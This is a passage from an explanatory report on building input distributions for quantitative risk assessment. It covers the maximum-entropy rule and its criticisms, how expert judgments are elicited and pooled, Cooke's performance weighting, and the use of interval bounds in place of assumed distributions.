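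*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) helps explain the choice of entropy with a counting argument. Suppose somebody repeats an experiment M times and records how often each value occurs. Many different sequences of results produce the same frequencies. When M is large, the logarithm of the number of these sequences, divided by M, is close to the entropy of the frequencies. The distribution with the greatest entropy is therefore the set of frequencies that can arise in the most ways. After 1,000 repetitions, frequencies whose entropy is 0.1 higher can arise in roughly e^100 times as many ways.

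### From constraints to a distribution

For a continuous quantity with density p(x), the sum becomes the integral −∫p ln p dx. Suppose the assessor knows the average, F₁, of some function f₁(x), the average, F₂, of another, and so on. If f₁(x) is x itself, for example, F₁ is the mean. Lagrange's method for finding a maximum under constraints is to add each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number:

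−∫p ln p dx + α(∫p dx − 1) + λ₁(∫p f₁ dx − F₁) + λ₂(∫p f₂ dx − F₂) + …

Raising the density slightly at a single point x changes this expression at the rate −ln p(x) − 1 + α + λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …. At the maximum that rate must be zero at every x, which gives

p(x) = e^(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) ÷ Z

where Z makes the total probability one. The assessor then adjusts the λs until the averages come out right.

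| What the assessor knows | Distribution with the greatest entropy |
|---|---|
| Lower and upper limits | Uniform |
| The quantity is positive, and its mean | Exponential |
| Lower and upper limits, and the mean | Exponential curve cut off at the limits |
| Mean and variance, with no limits | Normal |
| Mean and variance of the logarithm | Lognormal |
| Lower and upper limits, and some percentiles | Uniform between each percentile and the next |

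If only the limits are known, the exponent contains no functions of x, so the density is constant. A known mean adds a term in x, which makes the density exponential. A known variance adds a term in x², which makes it a bell curve. Known percentiles fix the probability in each interval between them, and the rule spreads that probability evenly across the interval.

The last row often applies when an expert supplies the percentiles. Mishra reports figures from Donald Langmuir, one of the experts consulted about Yucca Mountain, for how strongly sediments there hold the radioactive element neptunium. They were a minimum of 1 millilitre per gram, a 10th percentile of 10, a median of 40, a 95th percentile of 100 and a maximum of 1,000. The maximum-entropy rule spreads the top 5% of the probability evenly between 100 and 1,000, and this range contributes 40% of the mean, which is about 70. The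 density also falls by a factor of 135 at 100, which presumably does not reflect what Langmuir believed.

### Why a minimum, mode and maximum do not give a triangle

Mishra also reproduces a table of maximum-entropy distributions, based on Harr's 1987 textbook, that pairs a minimum, maximum and mode with a triangular distribution. EPA's Superfund manual makes the same pairing. It is a mistake because, on a range of width w, a triangular distribution has an entropy of ln w − 0.19 wherever its mode lies, which is less than the uniform distribution's ln w.

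An assessor who wants a peak can add a small bump to the uniform distribution at the mode. Shrinking the bump brings the entropy closer to ln w, the entropy of the uniform, so the rule leads back to the uniform and the mode has practically no effect. For the valve, the mean failure probability is then 5.0%, compared with 3.4% under the triangular distribution.

A triangular distribution has the greatest entropy if the assessor somehow knows the average logarithm of that distribution's own density. But any distribution has the greatest entropy under the equivalent constraint on its own density, so an assessor who is free to choose the constraints can get any shape.

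Two more pairings in Harr's table are wrong. It gives a beta distribution for a known range, mean and standard deviation, but the formula has x and x² in the exponent, so the result is usually a normal curve cut off at the limits. For a known average number of events, the table gives a Poisson distribution, but maximising the entropy of the number of events gives a geometric distribution. With an average of two events a year, the chance of a year with no events is 14% under the Poisson and 33% under the geometric.

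### A quantity with a mean of 0.1

Suppose an assessor knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1. For example, a regional survey may have found that 10% of the land is contaminated without recording how much of the contamination lies in each plot. The quantity is then the contaminated share of a plot, if all plots are the same size. Its greatest-entropy density is proportional to e^(−rx), and the mean fixes r through the equation

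1/r − 1/(e^r − 1) = 0.1

The solution is r = 9.995. The chance that the share exceeds 0.5 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r/2)), or 0.67%, so the assessor can report that about one plot in 150 is more than half contaminated. The survey did not measure this figure, and the calculation used no theory of how contamination spreads.

Other distributions have the same limits and the same mean:

| Contaminated share of a plot | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 |
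|---|---|
| Triangular from 0 to 0.3, with its peak at 0 | 0 |
| Beta with p = 1 and q = 9 | 0.2% |
| Greatest entropy | 0.7% |
| Beta with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9 | 7.7% |
| One plot in ten wholly contaminated, the others clean | 10% |

The limits and the mean alone allow any chance from zero to just under 20%. The last row would be right if the contamination came from old factories that each filled a plot. Its standard deviation is 0.3, against 0.1 for the maximum-entropy distribution. The rule therefore does not necessarily give the distribution with the greatest spread, and an assessor who uses it as a cautious default may badly understate the upper tail.

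### Who has used it

Nuclear engineers took up the idea early. *Controlling Principles for Prior Probability Assignments in Nuclear Risk Assessment* (Cook and Unwin, 1986) responded to the criticism that the field relied on inscrutable judgments with unjustified precision. Its principles of maximum uncertainty produce a probability density from no more information than a simple bounds calculation needs. *Constructing Probability Distribution* (Tierney, 1990) described a five-step procedure for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a radioactive waste repository in New Mexico. The procedure gave first priority to specialists' judgment and used site measurements when available. Where measurements were too few, analysts combined the specialists' judgment with the maximum-entropy rule. One purpose was to limit the spurious information that non-specialists often add through their assumptions.

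R. C. Lee and W. E. Wright published a 1994 paper on developing distributions for human exposure factors by maximum-entropy inference. Robert Lee, a risk analyst at the consultancy Golder Associates and apparently the same person, raised the rule before EPA's 1998 workshop in written comments that gave his own opinion as a participant, not the workshop's. Responding to EPA's doubts about theoretical distributions, he wrote that the maximum-entropy criterion lets an assessor fit them rigorously from various combinations of limited prior information. He saw a practical continuum between empirical and maximum-entropy distributions, and thought the important question was when the choice between them affects the assessment.

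### Whether the constraints contain everything the assessor knows

The argument for the rule has three premises:

- The constraints contain everything the assessor knows about the quantity.
- The assessor should choose a distribution that assumes nothing more.
- The distribution with the greatest entropy is the one that assumes least.

Knowledge often can't be expressed as constraints. Jaynes restricted the rule to what he called testable information, meaning information that anyone can check a proposed distribution against. As an example of untestable information, he imagined hearing that a wise man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. This is relevant if Jones is worth listening to, but there is no formula for using it.

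Much of what assessors know makes some distributions more plausible than others but doesn't fix an average or a percentile. For example, someone who has worked in the region may know that contamination there usually comes from a few large sites, which makes the distribution in the last row of the table more plausible than the maximum-entropy distribution. Turning such knowledge into a constraint requires another judgment, and two assessors may make it differently.

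The constraints also have to be true. If the mean share is 0.05 rather than 0.1, the chance of exceeding 0.5 falls from 0.67% to 0.005%, and if the mean is 0.2, the chance rises to 8.3%. A mean estimated from a dozen plots can easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. William Huber, another workshop participant, warned that nobody can estimate the uncertainty of a distribution fitted only to summary statistics. He advised deliberately overestimating it and testing how much it matters. The rule treats each mean as exact, but an assessor can follow this advice by repeating the calculation with several means.

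Jaynes accepted that the rule's predictions will be wrong if the constraints leave out something that affects the results, but he thought the rule was most useful in those cases. By 1900, physicists knew that a maximum-entropy calculation based on classical mechanics gave the wrong heat capacities. The calculation turned out to be missing the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels, and Jaynes counted its failure among the first clues to quantum theory.

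Those physicists had measurements that exposed the error. Assessors usually turn to maximum entropy because they lack such measurements, so they may not notice a missing constraint.

### Whether ignorance calls for a single distribution

When the assessor knows only the limits, the rule reduces to the much older principle of insufficient reason, now usually called the principle of indifference. Under this principle, which Laplace held, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities.

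Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, objected that the maximum-entropy rule turns a lack of knowledge into a positive claim. Infinitely many distributions fit between the limits, and the uniform distribution is only one of them. If the aim is to assume nothing beyond the constraints, the obvious answer is to keep every distribution that satisfies them.

Jaynes's best reply appeals to consistency. Two people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. Otherwise the result depends on personality, which he thought belonged in psychology, not statistics. Leonard Savage and other subjectivists disagreed, holding that reasonable people could assign different probabilities. But even if Jaynes was right, consistency does not require a single distribution. Two assessors who both report that the chance lies between zero and 20% agree just as well as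 two who both report 0.67%. They need a single distribution only because an ordinary Monte Carlo program won't run without one.

Philosophers have recently tried to defend indifference in other ways. Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* (2016), scores a person's probabilities by their distance from the truth. Someone with no evidence who wants the best worst-case score must give every possibility the same probability. The argument is valid for people that averse to risk, but they could equally well be averse to a different loss. A regulator who fears underestimating contamination, for example, has no reason to treat overestimates and underestimates alike.

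In *Principles of Indifference* (2019), Benjamin Eva replaces numerical probabilities with judgments that one possibility is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. He argues that a version of the principle of indifference can be defended if a person may also have no opinion about some comparisons. This represents ignorance more faithfully, but it does not provide the numbers a Monte Carlo program needs.

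### Whether entropy measures what an assessor assumes

The best-known objection is that the result depends on the scale, so the same information can give different probabilities for the same event. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides up to some maximum length. If length is uniformly distributed, the probability that a cube's side is at most half the maximum is 1/2. Such a cube has at most a quarter of the maximum face area and an eighth of the maximum volume, so the probability is 1/4 if area is uniformly distributed and 1/8 if volume is.

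The distribution that maximises −∫p ln p dx also depends on the scale the assessor chooses. If y is a function of x, the entropy of y equals the entropy of x plus the average logarithm of the slope of y against x. This average varies from one distribution to another, so the distribution with the greatest entropy for length is not the one with the greatest entropy for volume.

Jaynes answered that the integral was never the right formula. Shannon's theorem holds for a finite number of values. If the values become more and more closely packed, the entropy leads instead to

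−∫p ln(p ÷ m) dx

where m(x), the reference measure, describes how densely the values are packed around x. A change of scale alters p and m in the same way, so this quantity stays the same. The greatest-entropy solution is now m(x) multiplied by the earlier exponential and rescaled to total one.

If the only constraints are the variable's limits, the maximum-entropy distribution is the reference measure m(x), rescaled. The assessor therefore needs a distribution that represents ignorance before the rule can supply one. Jaynes acknowledged this and proposed deriving m(x) from the changes that leave the problem the same.

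Suppose two observers time random events with watches that run at different speeds, so that one observer's rates are always q times the other's. If both know nothing about the time scale, they should use the same density f for the rate. Because they are watching the same events, their probabilities must also agree, which requires f(x) = q × f(qx) for every q. The only solution is a density proportional to 1/x, the log-uniform shape.

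This density gives consistent answers for van Fraassen's cubes. If sides range from 1 to 100 centimetres, the chance that a side is at most 50 centimetres is 85%, whether the assessor works with length, area or volume. But the density needs a positive minimum. If the minimum is 0.1 centimetres, the chance rises to 90%, and as the minimum approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%. Van Fraassen states no minimum for his factory, so the method gives no answer in his example.

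Invariance also does not always identify a single state of ignorance. For an unknown probability θ, such as the chance that an untested substance dissolves in water, Jaynes derived a density proportional to 1 ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]. He showed that the uniform distribution describes someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and concluded that the right choice depends on the exact prior information.

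The difference is large for rare events. After 100 trials without a failure, an assessor who started from the uniform distribution puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1 in 102. One who started from Jaynes's density gets no usable probability, because the updated density is so concentrated near zero that its total is infinite.

Invariance works when the assessor knows that some change makes no difference, but often the assessor has no such knowledge. Suppose each patch in the contaminated plots is a square, with a mean area of 0.1 of the plot. The assessor can describe a patch by its area or by its side length, each as a share of the plot's. Maximum entropy on the area scale gives a 0.67% chance that the patch covers more than half the plot. On the side-length scale, with the same mean area, the chance is 2.5%, and no symmetry of the problem gives a reason to prefer either scale.

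Quantities with finitely many values have a similar problem, although Jaynes thought the rule might be the final solution for them. He derived the binomial distribution by maximising entropy over all possible sequences of successes and failures, given the average number of successes. With ten trials and an average of five successes, the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. If the assessor instead maximises entropy over the number of successes, all eleven numbers from 0 to 10 are equally likely, and the chance of ten is 9.1%. Sequences are the better choice if the trials are separate and unrelated, but deciding whether they are requires a judgment about the process. A modeller faces the same choice when deciding how many steps to divide an event into.

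### Conflict with Bayesian updating

The rule may conflict with ordinary probability theory even after the assessor has settled the scale. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony identified the problem in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971). A quantity with only three possible values, 1, 2 and 3, is enough to show it.

If the assessor knows only that a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, the rule gives each value a probability of 1/3. If the assessor then learns the mean, the maximum-entropy probabilities are proportional to 1, t and t², where t depends on the mean. The middle probability is the square root of the product of the other two, so it cannot exceed their average. It is therefore at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when the mean is 2. If the mean is 2.5, the three probabilities are about 12%, 27% and 62%.

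Under Bayesian updating, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might have after learning something, weighted by how likely each is. The maximum-entropy rule gives the middle of the three values a probability of 1/3 today, and never a higher one after the assessor learns the mean. The average can therefore be 1/3 only if the assessor is already certain that the mean is 2, which contradicts the assessor's claim to know nothing.

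Defenders of the rule reply that a statement about the mean of a distribution is not an event, so it has no probability to average over. In their view, the rule sets the starting distribution, and Bayesian updating revises it when observations arrive. This avoids the contradiction, but it does not suit an assessor who is uncertain about the mean of the contaminated shares and expects to learn it from next year's survey.

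In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), Teddy Seidenfeld showed that maximum entropy gives the same result as Bayesian updating from a uniform starting distribution when the new information is that some event occurred. With other kinds of information, the two can give different results. He also showed that redescribing the set of possibilities can change the maximum-entropy distribution even when every constraint still holds.

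### The axioms and the worst-case defence

In 1968, Jaynes thought it likely that someone could prove that no other quantity would serve in place of entropy. John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered such a proof in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy and the Principle of Minimum Cross-Entropy* (1980). They set four conditions for any method of revising a distribution to fit new constraints. The method must give a unique answer, and the answer must not depend on the choice of coordinates. Separate information about independent systems must lead to the same result whether the analyst treats the systems separately or together. The same must hold for separate information about different subsets of the possibilities.

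Shore and Johnson concluded that the only such method is to minimise cross-entropy, which measures how far the new distribution departs from the starting one. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the starting distribution is uniform.

This is a stronger defence than an appeal to the meaning of "information", but it defends only a method for revising distributions. The answer does not depend on the coordinates because the assessor supplies a starting distribution and converts it along with everything else. The axioms do not determine that starting distribution, so they do not settle the choice between the plot's area and side length. In *Can the Maximum Entropy Principle Be Explained as a Consistency Requirement?*, Jos Uffink (1995) also argued that the condition on independent systems is too strong. A weaker version, which Uffink found more reasonable, allows a family of alternative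 entropies.

Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid give a more practical defence in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004). Suppose a forecaster announces a density p and receives a penalty of −ln p(x) when the true value x appears. For the contaminated plots, the penalty under the greatest-entropy density is a constant plus r times x. Since the mean of x is 0.1, the average penalty is the same for every true distribution with that mean. Any other density has a higher average penalty if the true distribution is the greatest-entropy one. The rule therefore gives the lowest worst-case average penalty.

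The phrase "assumes least" has an exact meaning here, which an assessor can use to judge when the rule is suitable. An assessor who wants a reproducible summary of known averages and cares about errors across the whole range has a good reason to use it. Errors have different consequences when the decision is whether to inspect land for heavily contaminated plots, and a low logarithmic penalty does not protect against missing those plots.

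That decision depends on the 0.67% figure, which the assessor may be able to check with a random survey of 30 plots. If contamination fills one plot in ten, the survey has a 96% chance of finding at least one plot that is more than half contaminated, compared with 18% if the maximum-entropy distribution is right.

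## Turning expert judgments into distributions

The maximum-entropy rule needs constraints, and when nobody has measured a quantity, these usually come from a specialist's opinion. Many assessors skip the rule and ask the specialist for a distribution directly. EPA allowed this in the *Guiding Principles*, where it said that an expert's distribution can reflect the limits of current knowledge and help identify inputs worth measuring. But a distribution based wholly or mainly on judgment expresses the opinions of particular people, so it "may be subject to considerable bias".

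EPA therefore told assessors to be very explicit about any use of expert judgment, because readers might otherwise mistake the distribution for one based on hard data. If the distribution appreciably affects the result, the assessor has to highlight this when describing the uncertainty. Assessors can also use the judgment to pick a few plausible scenarios and analyse each separately.

A label shows where the numbers came from but not whether they are reliable. EPA's definition of an expert, taken from a 1996 radiation-protection report, requires training and experience, access to relevant information, the ability to use it, and recognition by peers or by the people running the study. Meeting this definition doesn't establish reliability either, because someone can satisfy all four conditions without ever having given an accurate probability.

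### Deciding what to ask

EPA distinguished informal from formal elicitation. Informal elicitation includes assessors' own judgments, brainstorming and casual conversations with specialists, with no structured effort to control bias. Formal elicitation follows a series of steps, which EPA took from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and costs considerably more. One example is EPA's elicitation on how fine airborne particles affect death rates, a case study in its 2014 white paper.

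The first step is to define the quantity. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise treating elicitation as a substitute for a measurement that is feasible in principle but not in practice. For the failure rate of a new pump, the analyst might ask how many of 10,000 such pumps would fail if they ran for a year under specified conditions. Two experts asked only "how reliable is the pump?" may assume different conditions or kinds of failure.

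The analyst also has to separate a quantity from the parameters of its distribution. The two are easily confused because people use "parameter" for both the constants that define a distribution and the inputs of a model. Suppose an analyst asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles of water intake in a town. One expert answers 0.5 and 2.5 litres a day, thinking of how intake varies among residents. Another answers 1.0 and 1.4, thinking of how uncertain the town's average is. They may hold the same opinion, but combining their answers would be meaningless because the first expert described variability and the second described uncertainty.

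Experts usually find it easier to estimate quantities that could in principle be counted than the parameters of a distribution. For example, few could directly estimate the standard deviation of the logarithm of water intake, but an analyst can ask them what share of residents drink more than two litres a day and work out the parameter from the answer.

*Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) describes an elicitation in Newcastle in which the analyst and two experts shared all the relevant data beforehand. For each quantity, the experts gave a median, a lower quantile and an upper quantile, and they checked the resulting distributions at a second meeting. They were not comfortable giving numbers for two of the probabilities, both about emergency-department admissions. An elicitation should let experts decline to give a number, because they will usually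 give one if the analyst insists.

The question about the outer quantiles was weaker because it asked for limits that the true value was "unlikely" to fall below or exceed, and people attach very different probabilities to that word. A stated probability, such as 1 in 20, is harder to misunderstand.

### Fitting a curve to three numbers

Suppose an expert gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the pump's yearly failure probability. Each number is ten times the one before, so a lognormal fits all three exactly. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

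s = ln(10% ÷ 1%) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean is

1% × e^(s²/2) = 2.7%

The mean is the chance that the pump fails next year, and it is 2.7 times the expert's median. About 40% of the mean comes from values above 10%, and the expert said only that there is a 5% chance of a value in that range.

This lognormal also puts 0.05% of its probability above 100%, which is impossible. Fitting a normal curve to the log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], avoids this because the log-odds can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The expert's three percentiles are not quite symmetric on this scale, so a normal curve cannot match all three exactly. A curve through the median gives outer percentiles of 0.096% and 9.6%, which are surely close enough to what the expert meant.

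The next table adds the maximum-entropy answer, which spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles and, at the ends, out to 0 and 100%.

| Curve | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance that the failure probability exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2.7% | 26% | 0.26% |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 2.5% | 22% | 0.07% |
| Uniform between percentiles | 5.5% | 82% | 2.8% |

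The first two curves have nearly the same mean, so the impossible values do little harm if the mean is all the assessor needs. For the chance of a very unreliable pump, the choice among the three changes the answer by a factor of about 40. (EPA's Region III would have accepted none of them, since it allowed only uniform and triangular shapes for judgments.)

The analyst should therefore tell the expert what each curve implies. The expert may never have considered whether the chance that the failure probability exceeds 50% is closer to 1 in 400 or 1 in 36, but may find one of these figures absurd. The expert can then revise the percentiles, or the analyst can change the curve. If the expert has no view, the analyst can run the model with each curve.

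A third percentile is useful even when the distribution has only two parameters, because it can show that the chosen family does not fit. If the expert had given a median of 3% with the same outer percentiles, no lognormal would have fitted, and the analyst would have had to look for a skewed alternative. In a computer-security model, *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a beta distribution to each expert's median and 90th percentile. Those two numbers determine the beta's two parameters, so the fit would not reveal a poor choice of family.

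### Combining several experts

Linear pooling averages the experts' densities:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

where the weights w add up to one. In a Monte Carlo analysis, the computer picks an expert at random according to the weights and then draws from that expert's distribution. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the densities instead, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product to total one.

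Suppose a second expert thinks the pump is a hundred times more reliable than the first expert does, and the analyst gives both equal weight.

| Distribution | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 2.7% |
| Second expert | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.027% |
| Linear pool | 0.1% | 0.0017% to 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.27% |

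The linear pool is wider than either expert's distribution because it includes the disagreement between them. The logarithmic pool is no wider than one expert's distribution, and it assigns 90% probability to a range that each expert thought only about 50% likely. It also assigns zero probability to any value that even one expert ruled out.

With logarithmic pooling, unlike linear pooling, the analyst gets the same result whether they update each expert's distribution with new data before pooling or update the pooled distribution afterwards. This makes it attractive when the experts' distributions largely overlap. When they contradict each other, as they do here, linear pooling seems safer, because at least one expert is probably badly wrong and nobody knows which.

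Some analysts combine experts' judgments by averaging their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert expected the value to be.

A similar problem arises with best guesses. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their linear pool was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted pool. Asking experts for full distributions therefore helps even when the assessor wants only a single number.

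*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* uses linear pools, one of which gives more weight to experts who rate their own expertise higher. It then takes the lowest of four averages as a cautious single value, which discards the disagreement the pools preserved. Self-rated expertise is also a doubtful basis for weights, since confident people are not necessarily accurate.

### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's Classical Model bases the experts' weights on a test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten seed questions from their own field, whose true answers are known or will become known. The beef question was one of these seed questions.

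For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These define four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. With N seed questions, if s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares in the bins and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones, the discrepancy is

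T = 2N[s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The accuracy score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a discrepancy at least this large, taken from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True values in each of the four bins | Caught by the 90% intervals | Accuracy score |
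|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.014 |

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide intervals, so a second score measures informativeness, which is how much more concentrated the expert's distributions are than a uniform distribution over the range of all the answers. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If B and C are twice as informative as A, which roughly means their intervals are half as wide, the weights for A, B and C are 78%, 19% and 3%. C's weight stays low because informativeness varies much less than accuracy.

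In the usual version, the analyst also sets a minimum accuracy score and gives no weight to experts below it. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

### How accurate the experts are

Psychologists typically find that people's 90% intervals contain the true value only about half the time. Specialists may do no better than novices, because their intervals tend to be closer to the truth but also narrower. On ten seed questions, an expert whose intervals contain half the true values gets an accuracy score of at most 0.014.

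The largest body of evidence on technical quantities comes from users of Cooke's method. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 professional studies conducted after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had an accuracy score below 0.05. These scores do not convert directly into hit rates, because an expert can also score this low by setting most medians too high or too low.

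The test may be too harsh. It treats the seed questions as independent, but their answers often share a cause. One panel had to estimate the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, so a worldwide surge would have made an expert wrong about all of them. In simulations by Calleo, the standard test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when the seed questions were strongly dependent. Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, which seem to overlap heavily with the 49. Assuming independence, 75% scored below 0.05. When the seed questions were counted as half as many independent ones, 53% did. Dependence might therefore explain many of the failures, but probably not most.

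Overconfidence can lower the mean of a fitted distribution as well as make it too narrow. Suppose the first pump expert's 90% interval, 0.1% to 10%, should be treated as a 50% interval. With the median still at 1% and a normal curve on the log-odds scale, the mean failure probability rises from 2.5% to 12%. An analyst who uses an overconfident expert's percentiles without adjustment may therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a rare event, even if the expert's median is sound.

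Long experience does not seem to make experts well calibrated unless they also get feedback. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reports a 1992 analysis by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that good calibration is usually limited to experts who regularly learn, in detail, how often they are wrong. Expert bridge players, for example, get such feedback with every hand.

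Experience can mislead, as it did the facility operators from EPA's 1998 workshop, who overlooked the surges in their own plant's releases. Since the surges made up 20 to 30% of the distribution, an estimated 95th percentile below them was actually no higher than the 80th. It might have helped to ask the operators what could cause an unusually large release, or to compare their estimates with a few weeks of monitoring. The workshop report doesn't record how the assessors asked the question.

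### Whether performance weights work on new questions

Performance weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the questions of interest. Analysts can rarely check this directly, because the true values seldom become known. Instead, they calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

Early results conflicted. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe a test by Robert Clemen in which performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers disagreed. All three left out one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the method then tests the combination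 on that same question.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold out two, and they averaged the scores over all of them. Performance weights scored better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen about once in five million times.

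Performance weights had a higher combined score, which is the product of accuracy and informativeness, because they gave narrower distributions. Their average accuracy score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so an assessor who is mainly worried about missing the truth could reasonably prefer equal weights. The advantage of performance weights also depended on having a good expert on the panel. They typically doubled the combined score when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, but raised it by only about 20% when that accuracy was below 0.5.

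These tests use Cooke's own score to evaluate his weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) instead used the logarithm of the probability density given to the true value. On that score, a Bayesian method of combining experts beat performance weights on most questions from 45 studies, although by a smaller margin than it beat equal weights or a randomly chosen expert. The comparison left out one question at a time, so it may have been unfair to performance weights. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions when every expert kept some weight, but gained little or nothing when the analyst optimised the minimum accuracy score. An analyst might do best to weight experts by their test scores without discarding most of the panel.

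There is stronger evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts whose answers came from different people. If differences in accuracy were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Equal weighting ignores these differences, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of panels may have none.

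### The case for and against asking

The best argument for elicitation is that judgment enters the assessment anyway. Somebody decides which curve to fit to a dozen measurements, where to truncate it and whether a surrogate population is similar enough. EPA acknowledged that all exposure assessments use expert judgment to some extent, and participants at the 1998 workshop called it an inherent part of the process. An assessor who chooses a uniform distribution without consulting experts is also relying on an opinion, usually an untested one. A formal elicitation at least records who made the judgment and why, and seed questions give some evidence of whether to trust it.

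This is a good argument for formal over informal judgment, but it does not show that formal judgment is good enough. Experts get no feedback on many of the quantities that most need elicitation. Engineers who estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened cannot learn from their errors, nor can people who forecast a disaster caused by AI.

Adding experts may not help much either, because they tend to have similar training and read the same literature. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) covers 698 experts in 40 panels and reports an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions. If errors have that correlation and equal variance, averaging 17 experts, about the average panel size, reduces random error only as much as averaging 2.3 independent ones. Agreement within a panel did not predict its performance. Experts who agreed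 with the rest of their panel tended to be more accurate than the others if the panel was generally accurate, but less accurate if it was not.

The right way to combine experts' judgments also depends on how much information the experts share. Suppose two experts start with a 10% probability that a pump design is faulty, and each then sees a test result that triples the odds. Both now say 25%. If they saw the same result, the combined answer is 25%. If they saw independent results, the odds should triple twice, which gives 50%. Either pooling method would give the same answer in both cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that no method of combining forecasts is best for every way that information can be divided among experts, so the analyst has to ask what information each judgment is based on.

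Experts can also influence which questions they answer. In the Newcastle elicitation, the analysts chose the two experts from the people who had helped build the model, and the experts also contributed to the evidence dossier. This was practical because they knew the subject, but they were unlikely to notice a possibility they had left out of the model themselves. The problem is worse with open surveys, where people also decide whether to respond. Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, and they want such surveys sharply distinguished from structured expert judgment.

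Seed questions can reduce these problems only if they resemble the question of interest. If an engineer predicted failures well for ten existing pumps, there is some reason to trust their prediction for an eleventh. The same record is much weaker evidence that they can predict failures in a machine that works on a different principle, even though their accuracy score is the same in both cases.

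## Using bounds or scenarios in place of a distribution

Every method described so far gives each input a single distribution. If the evidence supports only a range, or an expert can give only three percentiles, the assessor has to assume a distribution shape that nobody has observed. Scott Ferson, a risk analyst at the firm Applied Biomathematics, and several colleagues have argued that this step is unnecessary because a risk calculation can use the bounds directly.

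### Two ranges and 55 answers

*What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) describes a problem posted to an email list for risk analysts. The problem was to find the product of A and B, knowing only that A is between 0.2 and 0.4 and B is between 0.3 and 0.5.

About two thirds of the 55 respondents used interval analysis, which is arithmetic on ranges. The smallest possible product of A and B is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the largest is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the answer is "between 0.06 and 0.2". Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of them proposed a Monte Carlo analysis with uniform distributions for A and B. Two people suggested a uniform distribution for the product itself.

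The probabilistic answers have the same range but also give probabilities within it. If A and B are uniform and independent, the chance that the product exceeds 0.18 is 2.6%. If the product itself is uniform, the chance is 14%. The two ranges alone support neither figure, because A could always be close to 0.4 and B close to 0.5, in which case the product would always exceed 0.18.

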